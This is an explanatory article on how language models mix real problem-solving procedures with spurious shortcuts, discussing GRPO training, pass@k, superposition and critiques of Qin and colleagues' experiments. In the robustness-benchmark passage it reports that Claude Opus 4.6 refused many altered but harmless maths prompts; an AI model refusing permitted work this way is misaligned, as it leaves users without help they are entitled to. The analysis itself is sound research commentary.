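# Mixtures of genuine problem-solving and spurious shortcuts in language models

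## Rules, shortcuts and mixtures of the two

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. From the same training data, it can learn both a procedure that solves a kind of problem and a way of guessing the answer from features of the text that merely tended to appear with it. Machine-learning researchers have long studied such guessing under the name of shortcut learning. More recently, researchers have tested whether further training that rewards correct answers strengthens the procedure or the guessing in models that have both, or leaves both in place.

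### A pupil and a keyword

Psychologists see the same combination in schoolchildren. In an example from *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015), a bottle of olive oil costs 7 at the grocery store, which is 2 more than at the supermarket, and pupils have to find the supermarket price. A pupil who pictures the two shops subtracts and gets 5, while one who has learned that "more" means adding gets 9. A pupil who combines the two approaches can solve the problem properly but sometimes goes by the wording instead.

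She keeps guessing because it usually works. Daroczy and colleagues report that textbooks tend to use standard phrases and keywords that correlate highly with the correct solution. They also describe an extreme case in which an experimenter told 97 first and second graders how many sheep and goats were on a ship, then asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six of the pupils "solved" the problem using the numbers provided.

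The pupil's subtraction follows a *rule*, a procedure that gives the right answer because it uses what determines that answer. Adding because the problem contains the word "more" is a *shortcut*. It relies on a *cue*, here the word "more", that accompanied the right answer in training but does not determine it. The link between cue and answer is a *spurious correlation*, a regularity in the training examples that can fail elsewhere. If the supermarket charges 2 more than the grocery store, the problem is an *agreement item*, because the shortcut gives the right answer. The olive-oil problem as first stated is a *conflict item*, because the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

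Agreement items, on which different strategies give the same answer, cannot show which strategy was used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The pictures could be sorted by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All of these methods also work on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network did no better than chance, so it had been using position.

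A cue can be relevant to the problem, although formal definitions often require it to be irrelevant. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split an input into causal features and an attribute that correlates with the label in training but is not causally related to the task. A meaningless tag in front of a question fits that definition. The word "more" does not quite fit, because it is also needed to establish which shop is more expensive. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) makes the same observation about a graph-search task, where the shortcut uses relevant features in the wrong way. An experimenter can delete a tag and leave the problem intact, but has to reword the problem when the cue is "more", because deleting that word would destroy the problem.

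Programs that solve word problems have also made the pupil's mistake of choosing an operation by keyword. *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017) found that in a standard collection the verb "give" appeared only with subtraction, in both the training and the test problems. Existing solvers got every "give" question right, then failed on one where giving led to addition. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) tested language models of that period, including GPT-4 Turbo, with pairs such as "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" and "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob". Both sentences call for the same subtraction when the question is how many apples Bob has. Almost all the models did significantly worse when the keyword pointed to the wrong operation. This is evidence that the models are sensitive to the keyword, but it doesn't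 by itself show that they use a separate guessing strategy. Children may find the second wording harder simply because they must first turn the sentence round and can make a mistake in doing so.

### Training and sampling

A language model first goes through *pre-training* on a large body of text or, in small experiments, on a set of synthetic sequences. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This objective favours any regularity that improves prediction, whether or not it reflects the logic of a problem. For example, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, consider a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett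 Johansson was born. A model could answer by combining two facts, or it could produce "United States" because that name and the actress's occurred together in training.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training with the same objective, next-token prediction, but on example answers selected for the task. The model learns to imitate these answers.

To answer a question, the network computes a score *z* for each possible next token. A setting called the *sampling temperature*, *T*, governs how these scores become probabilities:

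p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that for the olive-oil problem "5" has a score of 2.0, "9" has 1.6 and everything else is negligible. The model answers 5 about 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring token approaches 100%. This limit is called *greedy decoding*. A model that looks reliable under greedy decoding can therefore give the wrong answer in 40% of samples at temperature 1.

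### What "a mixture" can mean

A model uses a *mixture of strategies* when it gives some weight to the rule and the rest to the shortcut. The term covers several different situations.

In one kind of mixture, the strategy depends on the prompt. The model might work out problems with small numbers and rely on the keyword when the numbers are large. It would use the same strategy every time it was given the same prompt.

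The strategy can also change between samples from the same prompt. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so one random word choice early in a solution can lead to a correct derivation or to a guess. In this case, a *mixture weight* can be defined as the share of answers, or of individual steps, that come from the rule.

Finally, the network may blend both sources of evidence in a single computation instead of switching between them. In the example above, suppose the working-out adds 2.0 to the score of "5" and the keyword adds 1.6 to the score of "9". The network performs the same computation every time, but the samples still split 60 to 40. In this case, a weight describes the strength of two influences, and no individual answer comes wholly from either strategy.

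The same ambiguity arises in developmental psychology. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* treats children's ways of judging quantity as competing processes with their own probabilities of activation, "or their respective weights if they are activated in parallel". Counting a language model's final answers to one prompt cannot show whether it switches between processes or blends them. Telling these apart requires changing the cue, reading the intermediate text or measuring activity inside the network.

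### Why reward depends on the kind of mixture

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model without example answers. The model samples its own answers, a program scores them, and the optimiser makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes simple answer matching, a binary signal for whether the final answer is correct, as the most common reward for mathematics.

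GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the RL method in most of the experiments on this subject. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. In its standard form, an answer with reward *r* receives the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The optimiser makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on the size of each update. If 3 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

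Whether GRPO can directly favor the rule over the shortcut depends on the kind of mixture. A model that averages 60% correct on 100 conflict items might always follow the rule on 60 of them and always follow the keyword on the other 40. The answers in each group are then all right or all wrong, so reward gives no direct signal for change, though training on other prompts may still have an effect because all prompts share the same weights. If the model instead follows the rule in 60% of samples on every item, about 98% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, and each of those groups shifts probability from the shortcut's answers to the rule's.

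The effect of RL is harder to predict when a model blends the rule and the shortcut. Reward will raise the probability of "5", but the network can do this without relying any less on the keyword. Doubling both scores, to 4.0 and 3.2, raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 69% without changing the ratio of the two influences. On a problem where the keyword has the higher score, the same doubling lowers the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 31%. Better accuracy after RL is therefore weak evidence that a model has moved from the shortcut to the rule.

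Agreement items are a further difficulty because both strategies earn full reward on them. The shortcut may even occur in a step before the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can run an unnecessary web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize the search.

### Two uses of "superposition"

Qin and colleagues trained a small model that memorised its training data and solved about 40% of problems whose cues had become uninformative. They inferred that it had learned "a superposition of the right problem solving strategy and one relying on spurious correlations". "Mixture" is a safer word for this combination of strategies, because "superposition" already has a different meaning in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a network.

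There the word refers to the way a network stores information. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, think of a network's activations, the numbers that it computes on the way to an output, as a space in which each feature of the input has its own direction. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles. It has room for far more that are almost at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions, at the cost of some interference between them. The toy network compresses a list of features *f* into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes as

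x = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were often active, Elhage and colleagues found that a two-dimensional network kept the two most important of five features and dropped the rest. With each feature absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit-length directions, activating one feature gives a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a suitable *b* can remove the small positive ones. The arrangement works because features that are rarely active seldom collide.

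Interpretability researchers still use the term in this sense, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) does. Neither kind of superposition implies the other. A network could represent the rule and the cue in perfectly separate directions even if both influence its answer. Another could pack thousands of features into shared dimensions while following a single correct rule.

### Precision, pass@k and coverage

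Benchmark reports usually give one accuracy figure, the share of problems that a model gets right on its first attempt. An accuracy of 60% on the 100 conflict items above could mean that the model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40, or that it has a 60% chance of solving each one. We can distinguish these cases by measuring the model's *precision* on each problem, which is the share of its sampled answers to that problem that are correct.

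*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, one samples *n* answers, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the *c* correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. With 10 samples, of which 2 are correct, and *k* = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Treating 0.2 as the true success rate instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This method underestimates pass@k on average, because errors in the estimated success rate do not cancel when the failure rate is raised to the power *k*. Benchmarks report the average over problems. For the 100 conflict items, pass@8 stays at 60% if the strategy depends on the prompt and exceeds 99.9% if every problem has a precision of 0.6.

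*Coverage* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many samples, at the model's best temperature. Qin and colleagues used 64 samples per problem and chose the temperature separately for each model. RL can change how sensitive a model is to temperature, so if models were compared at one fixed temperature, that change could look like a gain or loss in the problems they can solve.

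However, high coverage does not establish that a model has the rule. If a problem has ten possible answers, uniform random guessing has a 99.9% chance of hitting the correct one at least once in 64 attempts. Coverage is much more informative when there are many possible answers, as in most written mathematics, than in small synthetic tasks.

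## Wording-dependent errors in a small model's mathematics

Qin and colleagues began by training three Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes openly, with about 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion adjustable weights. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the same collection that were not used in training. They sampled 64 solutions to each test problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, before and after training. Most of their detailed results concern the 1.5-billion-weight model.

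### Planning and execution

A solution can fail because the model chose the wrong approach or because it carried out the right one incorrectly. To separate these failures, Qin and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a grader. The grader first summarized the necessary steps in the reference solution, leaving out the calculations. The *plan grade* is the share of a model's solutions that contain all of those steps. The *execution grade* is the share of those solutions that also carry out the steps correctly.

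Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Execution depended much more on size, and many of the failures were elementary. In one problem, the model had to compare three people's pay in different currencies. It made small conversion errors and got $39.72 for Navin and $39.59 for Ian, but still concluded that Ian earned the most. In another, it had to find the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. It divided 21 by six instead of three, got a side of 3.5 inches, and answered 21 inches instead of 42. The model may have used six because the word appears in the problem, but an ordinary slip could produce the same answer.

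The grades are rough, partly because the grader compares each solution with one reference approach and can count a valid alternative as a planning failure. Qin and colleagues reply that problems at this level mostly have a single approach of three or four steps, and they report that the grades closely matched their own checks by hand. The execution grade can also fail a solution that reaches the right final answer, as it did in three of the five randomly chosen execution failures that they print. One of these solutions garbles the digits of 0.274 but still correctly names 4 as the last nonzero digit, and GRPO would have given it full reward. The execution grade therefore measures the quality of the written reasoning as well as whether the final answer is right.

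### "Unit" or "block"

To see where execution goes wrong, Qin and colleagues built a tool that merges the sampled solutions to a problem into a tree. Solutions share a path until their wording differs, and there the tree branches. Each node shows the probability that the model reaches it and the share of solutions through it that end correctly. After looking at trees for 30 MATH-500 problems, the researchers concluded that the models apply mathematical and logical steps probabilistically, and that the formatting or phrasing of the solution so far often influences which step comes next.

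Their main example comes from the 1.5-billion-weight model. At one point, some solutions continue with "unit" and others with "block". The researchers judge the choice irrelevant to the meaning, yet the chance of a correct answer depended heavily on it. If they are right, this is the kind of mixture that varies between samples from the same prompt, because a single word makes the model more or less likely to produce a sound derivation.

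There is good reason to read the difference as causal, because the fork works like a small randomised trial. Both branches share the prompt and every word up to the fork. The sampler then picks the next word at random, according to the model's probabilities, and this random choice affects the rest of the solution only through the word chosen. Comparing finished solutions that contain "unit" with finished solutions that contain "block" would give much weaker evidence, because those solutions could also differ in earlier choices.

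However, the researchers picked the example after inspecting the trees, and chance alone produces some forks with large gaps in accuracy. If 64 solutions split evenly at a fork and each has a 50% chance of being correct whichever word it uses, the two branches will still differ by at least 25 percentage points about 6% of the time. Thirty trees contain many forks, and most of those further down have far fewer than 64 solutions passing through them, so a search through all of them will find gaps of this size. Testing whether a word matters takes little compute. One can add each word to the same prefix, sample a few hundred new continuations from both, and compare their accuracy. To learn how common such forks are, one would also have to choose them by a rule fixed in advance.

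Even if the word were confirmed to affect the errors, the model might not be using a shortcut. Qin and colleagues attribute the errors to superficial patterns in the training data, which is plausible, but this is an inference because a solution tree contains no information about that data. "Block" might instead lead the model to set up the problem more clumsily, with more places to make a mistake. The model would then be following the same procedure throughout, with an error rate that depends on how it phrases things.

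### What GRPO changed

Before GRPO, raising the sampling temperature lowered the 1.5-billion-weight model's precision on easy problems and slightly improved its success on harder ones. After GRPO, temperature made little difference. Qin and colleagues call this *temperature distillation*, because the training makes the correct solution more likely at any temperature. They found the same pattern in the other two sizes, on other benchmarks and in a model from another family.

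The size of the improvement depended on how often the model had solved a problem before GRPO. On training problems, the largest gain was about 45 percentage points, for problems previously solved in about 40% of samples. On test problems, it was about 35 points, for those previously solved in about 60% of samples. Problems that the model already solved reliably had little room to improve. Of the problems it had never solved, GRPO enabled it to solve two in the training subset and none in the test set. The researchers call this limit the *coverage wall*.

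Much of this is what one would expect if GRPO simply sharpened the model's existing preferences. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. Halving the temperature of that choice squares the probabilities and rescales them so that they add up to one:

0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90%

The model has gained 30 points without learning anything about the problem. Qin and colleagues note that at 60% precision, a majority vote among the samples would have produced the right answer anyway. Sharpening can also help starting from 40% precision if the wrong answers are scattered. If a cue leads all the wrong samples to the same answer, sharpening lowers accuracy, as in the earlier example where the keyword had the higher score.

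The researchers define the coverage wall as the limit of pass@k with unlimited samples, but they measured it with only 64, repeating the measurement with five random seeds. In their test of the 1.5-billion-weight model, pass@k was still rising by a roughly constant amount each time *k* doubled. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64, so "no new problems" means none solved within 64 attempts. The researchers also used the MATH test set to decide when to stop training. This is a design flaw, but it should have favoured the trained model, so it cannot easily explain why that model solved nothing new.

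Kim, Shrestha and colleagues reported a less benign version of the same result in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, where RL on verifiable answers improved accuracy on the easier questions but reduced it on the hardest ones. Researchers also disagree about what coverage measures. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that such training promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses.

### Why fewer errors may leave the cues in place

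Qin and colleagues suspected that temperature distillation made the model's solutions less sensitive to spurious cues. To test this, they used GPT-4.1-mini to label the mistakes in the solutions with execution failures. It marked basic factual errors as elementary or high-school level, and separately marked basic failures of logic, such as a solution that contradicts itself. After GRPO there were significantly fewer elementary and logical errors, but high-school-level factual errors did not fall meaningfully.

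This fits the idea that RL stabilised what the model could already do. So does a further experiment in which the researchers ran GRPO separately on each of seven subjects, including geometry, algebra and number theory. The gains were about the same in every subject they tested, whereas they should have been largest in the training subject if the model had learned new mathematics.

The labels are not very reliable. In one of the printed examples, the grader calls a step in modular arithmetic incorrect, then works it out and gets the same result as the model. Random mislabelling would tend to make any difference between the models before and after training look smaller, so it probably did not create the fall in elementary errors. The results also cover only some of the mistakes, because the grading instructions excluded slips in calculation and algebra from the count of factual errors.

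A larger problem is that an error count does not measure dependence on a cue. Suppose that, at the fork described above, the model writes "unit" half the time and "block" half the time, and that 80% of solutions succeed after "unit" but only 40% after "block". Overall precision is 60%. GRPO could raise it in two quite different ways:

| | Chance of writing "unit" | Success after "unit" | Success after "block" | Overall precision |
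|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| The model avoids the bad word | 95% | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| The word stops mattering | 50% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

(The figures are invented for illustration.) In both cases the model makes fewer mistakes and its solutions become more consistent. But a model that merely avoids "block" is as sensitive to the word as before, and will fail just as often when something else introduces it, such as a problem about blocks. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by inserting "block" and measuring how often the model recovers, before and after training. Counting errors in freely sampled solutions can't distinguish them, because errors fall in both cases.

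GRPO rewards the model for avoiding the word "block". Solutions that use "unit" earn above-average reward in their group, so the optimiser makes all of their tokens more likely, including "unit". GRPO doesn't separately reward the model for reasoning correctly after it writes "block", but the model may still learn to do so, because successful solutions that contain "block" also receive positive advantages. The error labels don't show which effect is larger.

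### Giving the model a plan

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied planning and execution by giving a model a plan rather than grading the plans it produced. GPT-4.1 extracted an outline of the main steps from each reference solution, a second automated check looked for faults, and graduate students then reviewed the results. If a model fails because it cannot find the approach, a correct outline should help.

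Training started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without supervised fine-tuning, and used GRPO on 40,000 problems. A second round used 5,700 problems that the trained model had failed to solve in 20 attempts, with parts of the solutions added as hints. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44% to 80% in the first round and to 81% in the second.

The outline made the base model worse on four of five benchmarks and helped only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The RL-trained models held steady or improved slightly, except on AIME24, the 2024 papers of a difficult American competition, where the final model's score fell from 50.4% to 47.9%. Since AIME24 has 30 problems and the researchers averaged over eight answers to each, the drop amounts to six answers out of 240, too few to support a strong conclusion.

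Wang and colleagues suggest that RL helps models form and follow their own strategies, while Qin and colleagues found that GRPO has little effect on planning. These claims seem to conflict but may be compatible, because plan grades on MATH-500 were already high before RL, and a test with supplied plans does not measure how well a model plans by itself. A simpler explanation for the base model's trouble with supplied plans is that additional text of any kind seems to lower its performance. When the researchers supplied relevant definitions and theorems instead of a plan, its performance fell again, by 5.4% on average, while the two trained models improved by 4.3% and 4.2%.

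That makes the experiment more relevant to cues than its authors intended. A correct outline doesn't change a problem's answer, so a model that reliably solved the problem without the outline should still solve it with the outline added. The base model often did not, and RL reduced this sensitivity. Unlike an error count, the experiment tested how changing the input affected the model's performance. But the researchers varied useful mathematical content, and a model that remains stable when given a good outline could still be thrown off by a misleading word.

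They also broke each problem into a chain of smaller questions and counted a success only if the model answered all of them correctly. On AIME24 the final model solved 50.4% of the original problems but completed only 17.5% of the chains. This gap doesn't establish that most of its correct answers came from guessing, because the all-or-nothing score is harsh. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each of five questions correctly would complete the chain only 33% of the time. A model may also solve the original problem by a method that doesn't involve the chosen questions.

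### Do newer models still depend on wording?

Testing models on altered versions of known problems is an established practice. *TREAT* (2026) lists several older benchmarks of this type, including GSM-Symbolic, on which earlier models lost accuracy when researchers changed a problem's template or added an irrelevant clause. Models from 2026 still change some answers when the form of a problem changes, but the stronger ones appear to lose little accuracy in plain mathematics.

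*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. With ordinary written reasoning, the model's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified versions than on the originals, and it solved the original but failed the modified version for 1.8% of the problems. These figures may overstate its dependence on wording, because the benchmark changes numbers as well as names, and some of the failures could be arithmetic errors.

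In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible transformations to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 without changing the numbers or the logic, and told the models how to undo each transformation. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score regardless of its mathematical ability. The open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%.

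Only a few of the transformations resemble rewording, such as adding "not not" before an adjective or swapping words for their opposites and supplying the definitions. Others reverse the letters of every word, interleave two problems or wind the text around a grid. A model can fail on these because it cannot reconstruct the question. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the token limit. The 54% is therefore a poor estimate of how much the open-weight models rely on cues.

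More ordinary changes of form can also alter the result. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five models on the same problems written as stories, as equations in words and as equations in symbols, and found that they frequently got one version right and another wrong. However, the versions are mathematically equivalent but not equally hard, because a story requires the solver to set up the equation, while a symbolic version supplies it. Sampling can also produce reversals when the wording has no effect. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time regardless of the wording, one of two independent samples will be right and the other wrong about 48% of the time. A reversal rate across versions is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for repeated samples of an identical prompt.

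A directional difference is harder to dismiss as noise, since random reversals should go both ways equally often. In *MathAdv* (2026), specialists rewrote theorem-proving problems without changing the mathematics. Most of the models solved only the original version of a problem more often than only the rewritten one. Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 solved several problems only in the original version and none only in the rewritten version. But the counts are small, and a set of four reversals, for example, would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The asymmetry could come from reliance on familiar phrasing, or from the rewritten problems being slightly harder to read.

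*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the test closest to the Qwen2.5 experiments. It ran a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, already trained with GRPO, on MATH-500 under five paraphrases of the system prompt, the general instructions that precede every problem. With greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling, accuracy changed only modestly. This is reassuring, but the average could hide some dependence on wording, because individual problems can switch between right and wrong while overall accuracy stays level. The paraphrases also changed only the instructions, whereas "unit" and "block" were words the model itself wrote partway through a solution.

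## A synthetic task with a rule and a misleading cue

The training data of a model like Qwen2.5 are too large and varied for anyone to trace why the word "block" misleads it. Qin and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which they controlled all the training data and included a misleading cue. They wanted the task to reproduce three effects of GRPO that they had seen in mathematics. GRPO had made accuracy depend less on the sampling temperature, added little coverage, and improved performance more on the training problems than on the test problems.

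### States, actions and problem states

Each problem gives a starting state and an encoded list of actions. The model has to decode the actions, apply them in order, and write down each action and the resulting state. There are 20 states and 20 actions, each numbered from 0 to 19. A 20-by-20 *state table* gives the next state for every combination of state and action. The researchers filled this table with random numbers and used it for all problems. The table never appears in the prompt, and its entries follow no pattern, so the model has to memorize all 400.

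The encoding uses *problem states*, also numbered from 0 to 19. They have a table of their own, which gives the next problem state for every combination of problem state and action. If *s* is a state, *p* a problem state and *a* an action, the two tables work in parallel:

sₜ₊₁ = T_S(sₜ, aₜ),  pₜ₊₁ = T_P(pₜ, aₜ)

The prompt shows the whole sequence of problem states but not the actions. The researchers arranged each row of the problem-state table so that the 20 actions lead to 20 different problem states. A model that has learned the table can therefore infer each action from two successive problem states. This would not work with the ordinary states, because two actions can lead from one state to the same next state.

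To make a problem, the researchers' program goes through four steps:

1. It picks the number of actions, from 5 to 10, with equal probability.
2. It picks a starting state and a starting problem state at random.
3. For each step of the solution, it draws an action, looks up the next state and the next problem state in the two tables, and draws a cue token numbered from 0 to 19.
4. It adds ten irrelevant tokens, each a random number from 0 to 19.

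The prompt consists of the starting state, then the problem states with a cue between each pair, then the irrelevant tokens and a colon. A letter before each number shows its type: S for a state, P for a problem state, C for a cue and I for an irrelevant token. The answer alternates between states and actions, with each action marked by the letter A.

The irrelevant tokens don't affect the solution, but they make it possible to memorise problems. Ten numbers from 0 to 19 can form about 10 trillion sequences, so each sequence is practically unique and identifies its problem.

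### One problem, solved in two ways

Take a problem with only two actions, shorter than any in the experiment. Its prompt begins S 4 P 7 C 9 P 12 C 15 P 3. These are the parts of the two tables that matter (the numbers are invented):

| Table | Starting from | Action 2 leads to | Action 5 leads to | Action 11 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem states | 7 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Problem states | 12 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
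| States | 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| States | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

A model that follows the rule uses the problem states to choose each action. Only action 2 leads from problem state 7 to 12, and in the state table it leads from state 4 to state 16. Only action 11 leads from problem state 12 to 3, and in the state table it leads from state 16 to state 0. The answer is S 4 A 2 S 16 A 11 S 0.

A model that follows the cue ignores the problem states. Suppose cue 9 usually accompanied action 2 in pre-training, and cue 15 usually accompanied action 5. The model again starts with action 2, which happens to agree with the rule, and reaches state 16. It then chooses action 5, which conflicts with the rule, and ends in state 9. Its answer is S 4 A 2 S 16 A 5 S 9.

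The synthetic task resembles the MATH-500 experiments less closely than it first appears. Both ways of answering use the state table, and the cue replaces only the decoding of the actions. The researchers call this decoding "planning" and looking up the states "execution". In the MATH-500 experiments, they had attributed failures of execution to spurious cues, and those cues were words that the model itself had written.

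### Tying the cue to the action

For the pre-training data, Qin and colleagues gave each action its own set of 20 cue probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities that add up to one. They set the distribution's parameter, which controls how even the probabilities are, to 0.3. A large parameter would give all 20 cues a probability close to 5%, but with a parameter below one, a few cues have most of the probability and many almost never occur.

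One way to express how strongly this ties cues to actions is to square the 20 probabilities and add them up. The result is the chance that two occurrences of the same action come with the same cue. For *K* cues and a parameter β, its expected value is

E[Σ pᵢ²] = (β + 1) / (Kβ + 1) = 1.3 / 7 ≈ 0.19

If each action's 20 cues were equally likely, the sum of their squared probabilities would be 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The actual cues are about as concentrated as if each action had five or six equally likely cues.

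This link is fairly loose. If all actions were equally common, a solver that always named the action most associated with the cue would be right on about 28% of the steps in the pre-training data, compared with 5% for blind guessing. It would get every action right in only about 0.2% of the shortest problems. So unlike the pupil's keyword, which usually gives the right answer, this cue was never reliable enough to solve whole problems alone. It could only have helped with single steps, mostly before the model learned the problem-state table.

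The model had a second reason to learn the link between cues and actions. The listed settings suggest that pre-training covered the prompt as well as the answer, so the model was trained to predict each problem state from the tokens before it. The cue comes just before the state and helps predict it, because nothing earlier in the prompt determines the action. By the time the model writes its answer, the problem states determine every action and the cue is redundant. A model could therefore learn which cues go with which actions without using that link in its answers.

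For the RL and test problems, the researchers drew the cues uniformly, so following the cue is right on only 5% of steps. Practically all of these problems are conflict items. The researchers also made all 20 actions equally likely from every state. In pre-training, the action probabilities had depended on the current state, again through a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3, so a few actions were common from each state and others were very rare.

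### The plateau near 40%

The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with four layers and roughly a million weights. They pre-trained it on 200,000 sequences and kept 128 problems for RL and 512 for testing. During pre-training, accuracy on both smaller sets levelled off at about 40%. The two sets came from the same distribution, so any difference between them at this stage was due to chance. Qin and colleagues report that the model memorised all the pre-training sequences.

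From this contrast they concluded that the model had learned a superposition of the right strategy and one based on spurious correlations. They give the argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it needs something like the following premises:

1. A model can reduce its errors on the pre-training data by decoding the problem states or by going by the cue.
2. In the new problems the cue carries no information about the action.
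3. A model that used only the cue would therefore fail nearly all the new problems, and a model that used only the rule would solve nearly all of them.
4. The model solved about 40%.
5. Nothing except its reliance on spurious correlations stopped it from solving the rest.

There is good evidence that the model had learned to decode problem states. With uniform cues, a model that followed the cue would get all five actions of the shortest problems right about three times in ten million. The researchers do not say whether an answer had to be right at every step or only in its last state, but even if only the last state counted, a random one would be correct just 5% of the time. Both rates are far below 40%, so a model could not reach that score without using the problem states.

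There is much less evidence that the cue was responsible for the other 60%. Accuracy was low after the cue changed between pre-training and testing, but the frequencies of the actions changed too. A model can also fail on 60% of problems without having two strategies, because occasional slips in one procedure can give the same score when a problem has many steps.

### Gaps in the state table

The change in the frequencies of the actions is a serious difficulty for the argument, because it means that the model was tested on facts it had hardly ever seen. The 200,000 pre-training sequences contain about 1.5 million steps, or 75,000 from an average state. From that state, a few actions occur thousands of times and others may not occur at all. If *p* is the probability of one action from one state, the expected share of combinations that never occur is

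E[(1 − p)⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 6%

where the average runs over the values of *p* that the Dirichlet distribution produces. That leaves about 23 of the 400 entries in the state table that the model had no opportunity to learn. Test problems choose their actions evenly, so about 35% of them contain at least one of these entries. A model that decodes every action correctly and ignores the cue completely can still only guess the next state at that point, and it will be right about one time in 20.

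A single example may not be enough to learn an entry either. If the model needed ten examples of each combination, it would have learned every entry required for only about 38% of the test problems. That is very close to the observed plateau, without any help from the cue. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and another would give a different percentage, so the match could be a coincidence. Even so, the match makes the plateau alone poor evidence for the superposition claim.

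A slightly weaker claim could still hold. A model that expects certain actions from certain states is also relying on a spurious correlation, which is a different shortcut from the cue. Qin and colleagues refer to "spurious correlations" in general, which could include this one. The term can't cover the gaps in the state table, which are missing knowledge.

The answer format would make these explanations easy to tell apart. A misleading cue should cause errors in the actions the model writes, while a gap in the state table should cause errors in the states. Counting how often the first mistake in a failed answer is an action and how often it is a state would show which problem is more common. When the model writes a wrong action, one could check whether that action usually accompanied the cue in pre-training or usually followed the state.

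The cue also points to the correct action by chance on about 190 of the roughly 3,800 steps in the 512 test problems. A model that relies on the cue should do better on those steps than on the others. The researchers report none of these comparisons, either before or after RL. They have published their code, and pre-training took about three minutes on a single graphics processor, so such checks would take very little effort.

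### Did the model memorise its training data?

The appendix lists one epoch of pre-training, meaning a single pass through the data. With 200,000 sequences in batches of 64, that makes 3,125 updates, close to the roughly 3,000 steps the researchers mention when they describe their computing resources. A network with a million weights is unlikely to have memorized 200,000 sequences after processing each one once. If it did well on them, it had more likely learned to solve problems of that kind. The listed settings might also be wrong or belong to a different run.

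Whether the model memorised its training problems matters for the superposition claim because it affects how we explain the fall to 40%. A model that had memorised them, perhaps by their fingerprints of irrelevant tokens, would do worse on any new problem, so its score on new problems would be little evidence about the cue. If the model had not memorised them, the fall must come from the way the new problems differ from the old ones, and the cue could be one cause. Testing the model on new problems with the same cue and action frequencies as the pre-training data could distinguish the two cases, because a model that had merely memorised would fail on those as well. The researchers describe only test sets in which both frequencies have changed.

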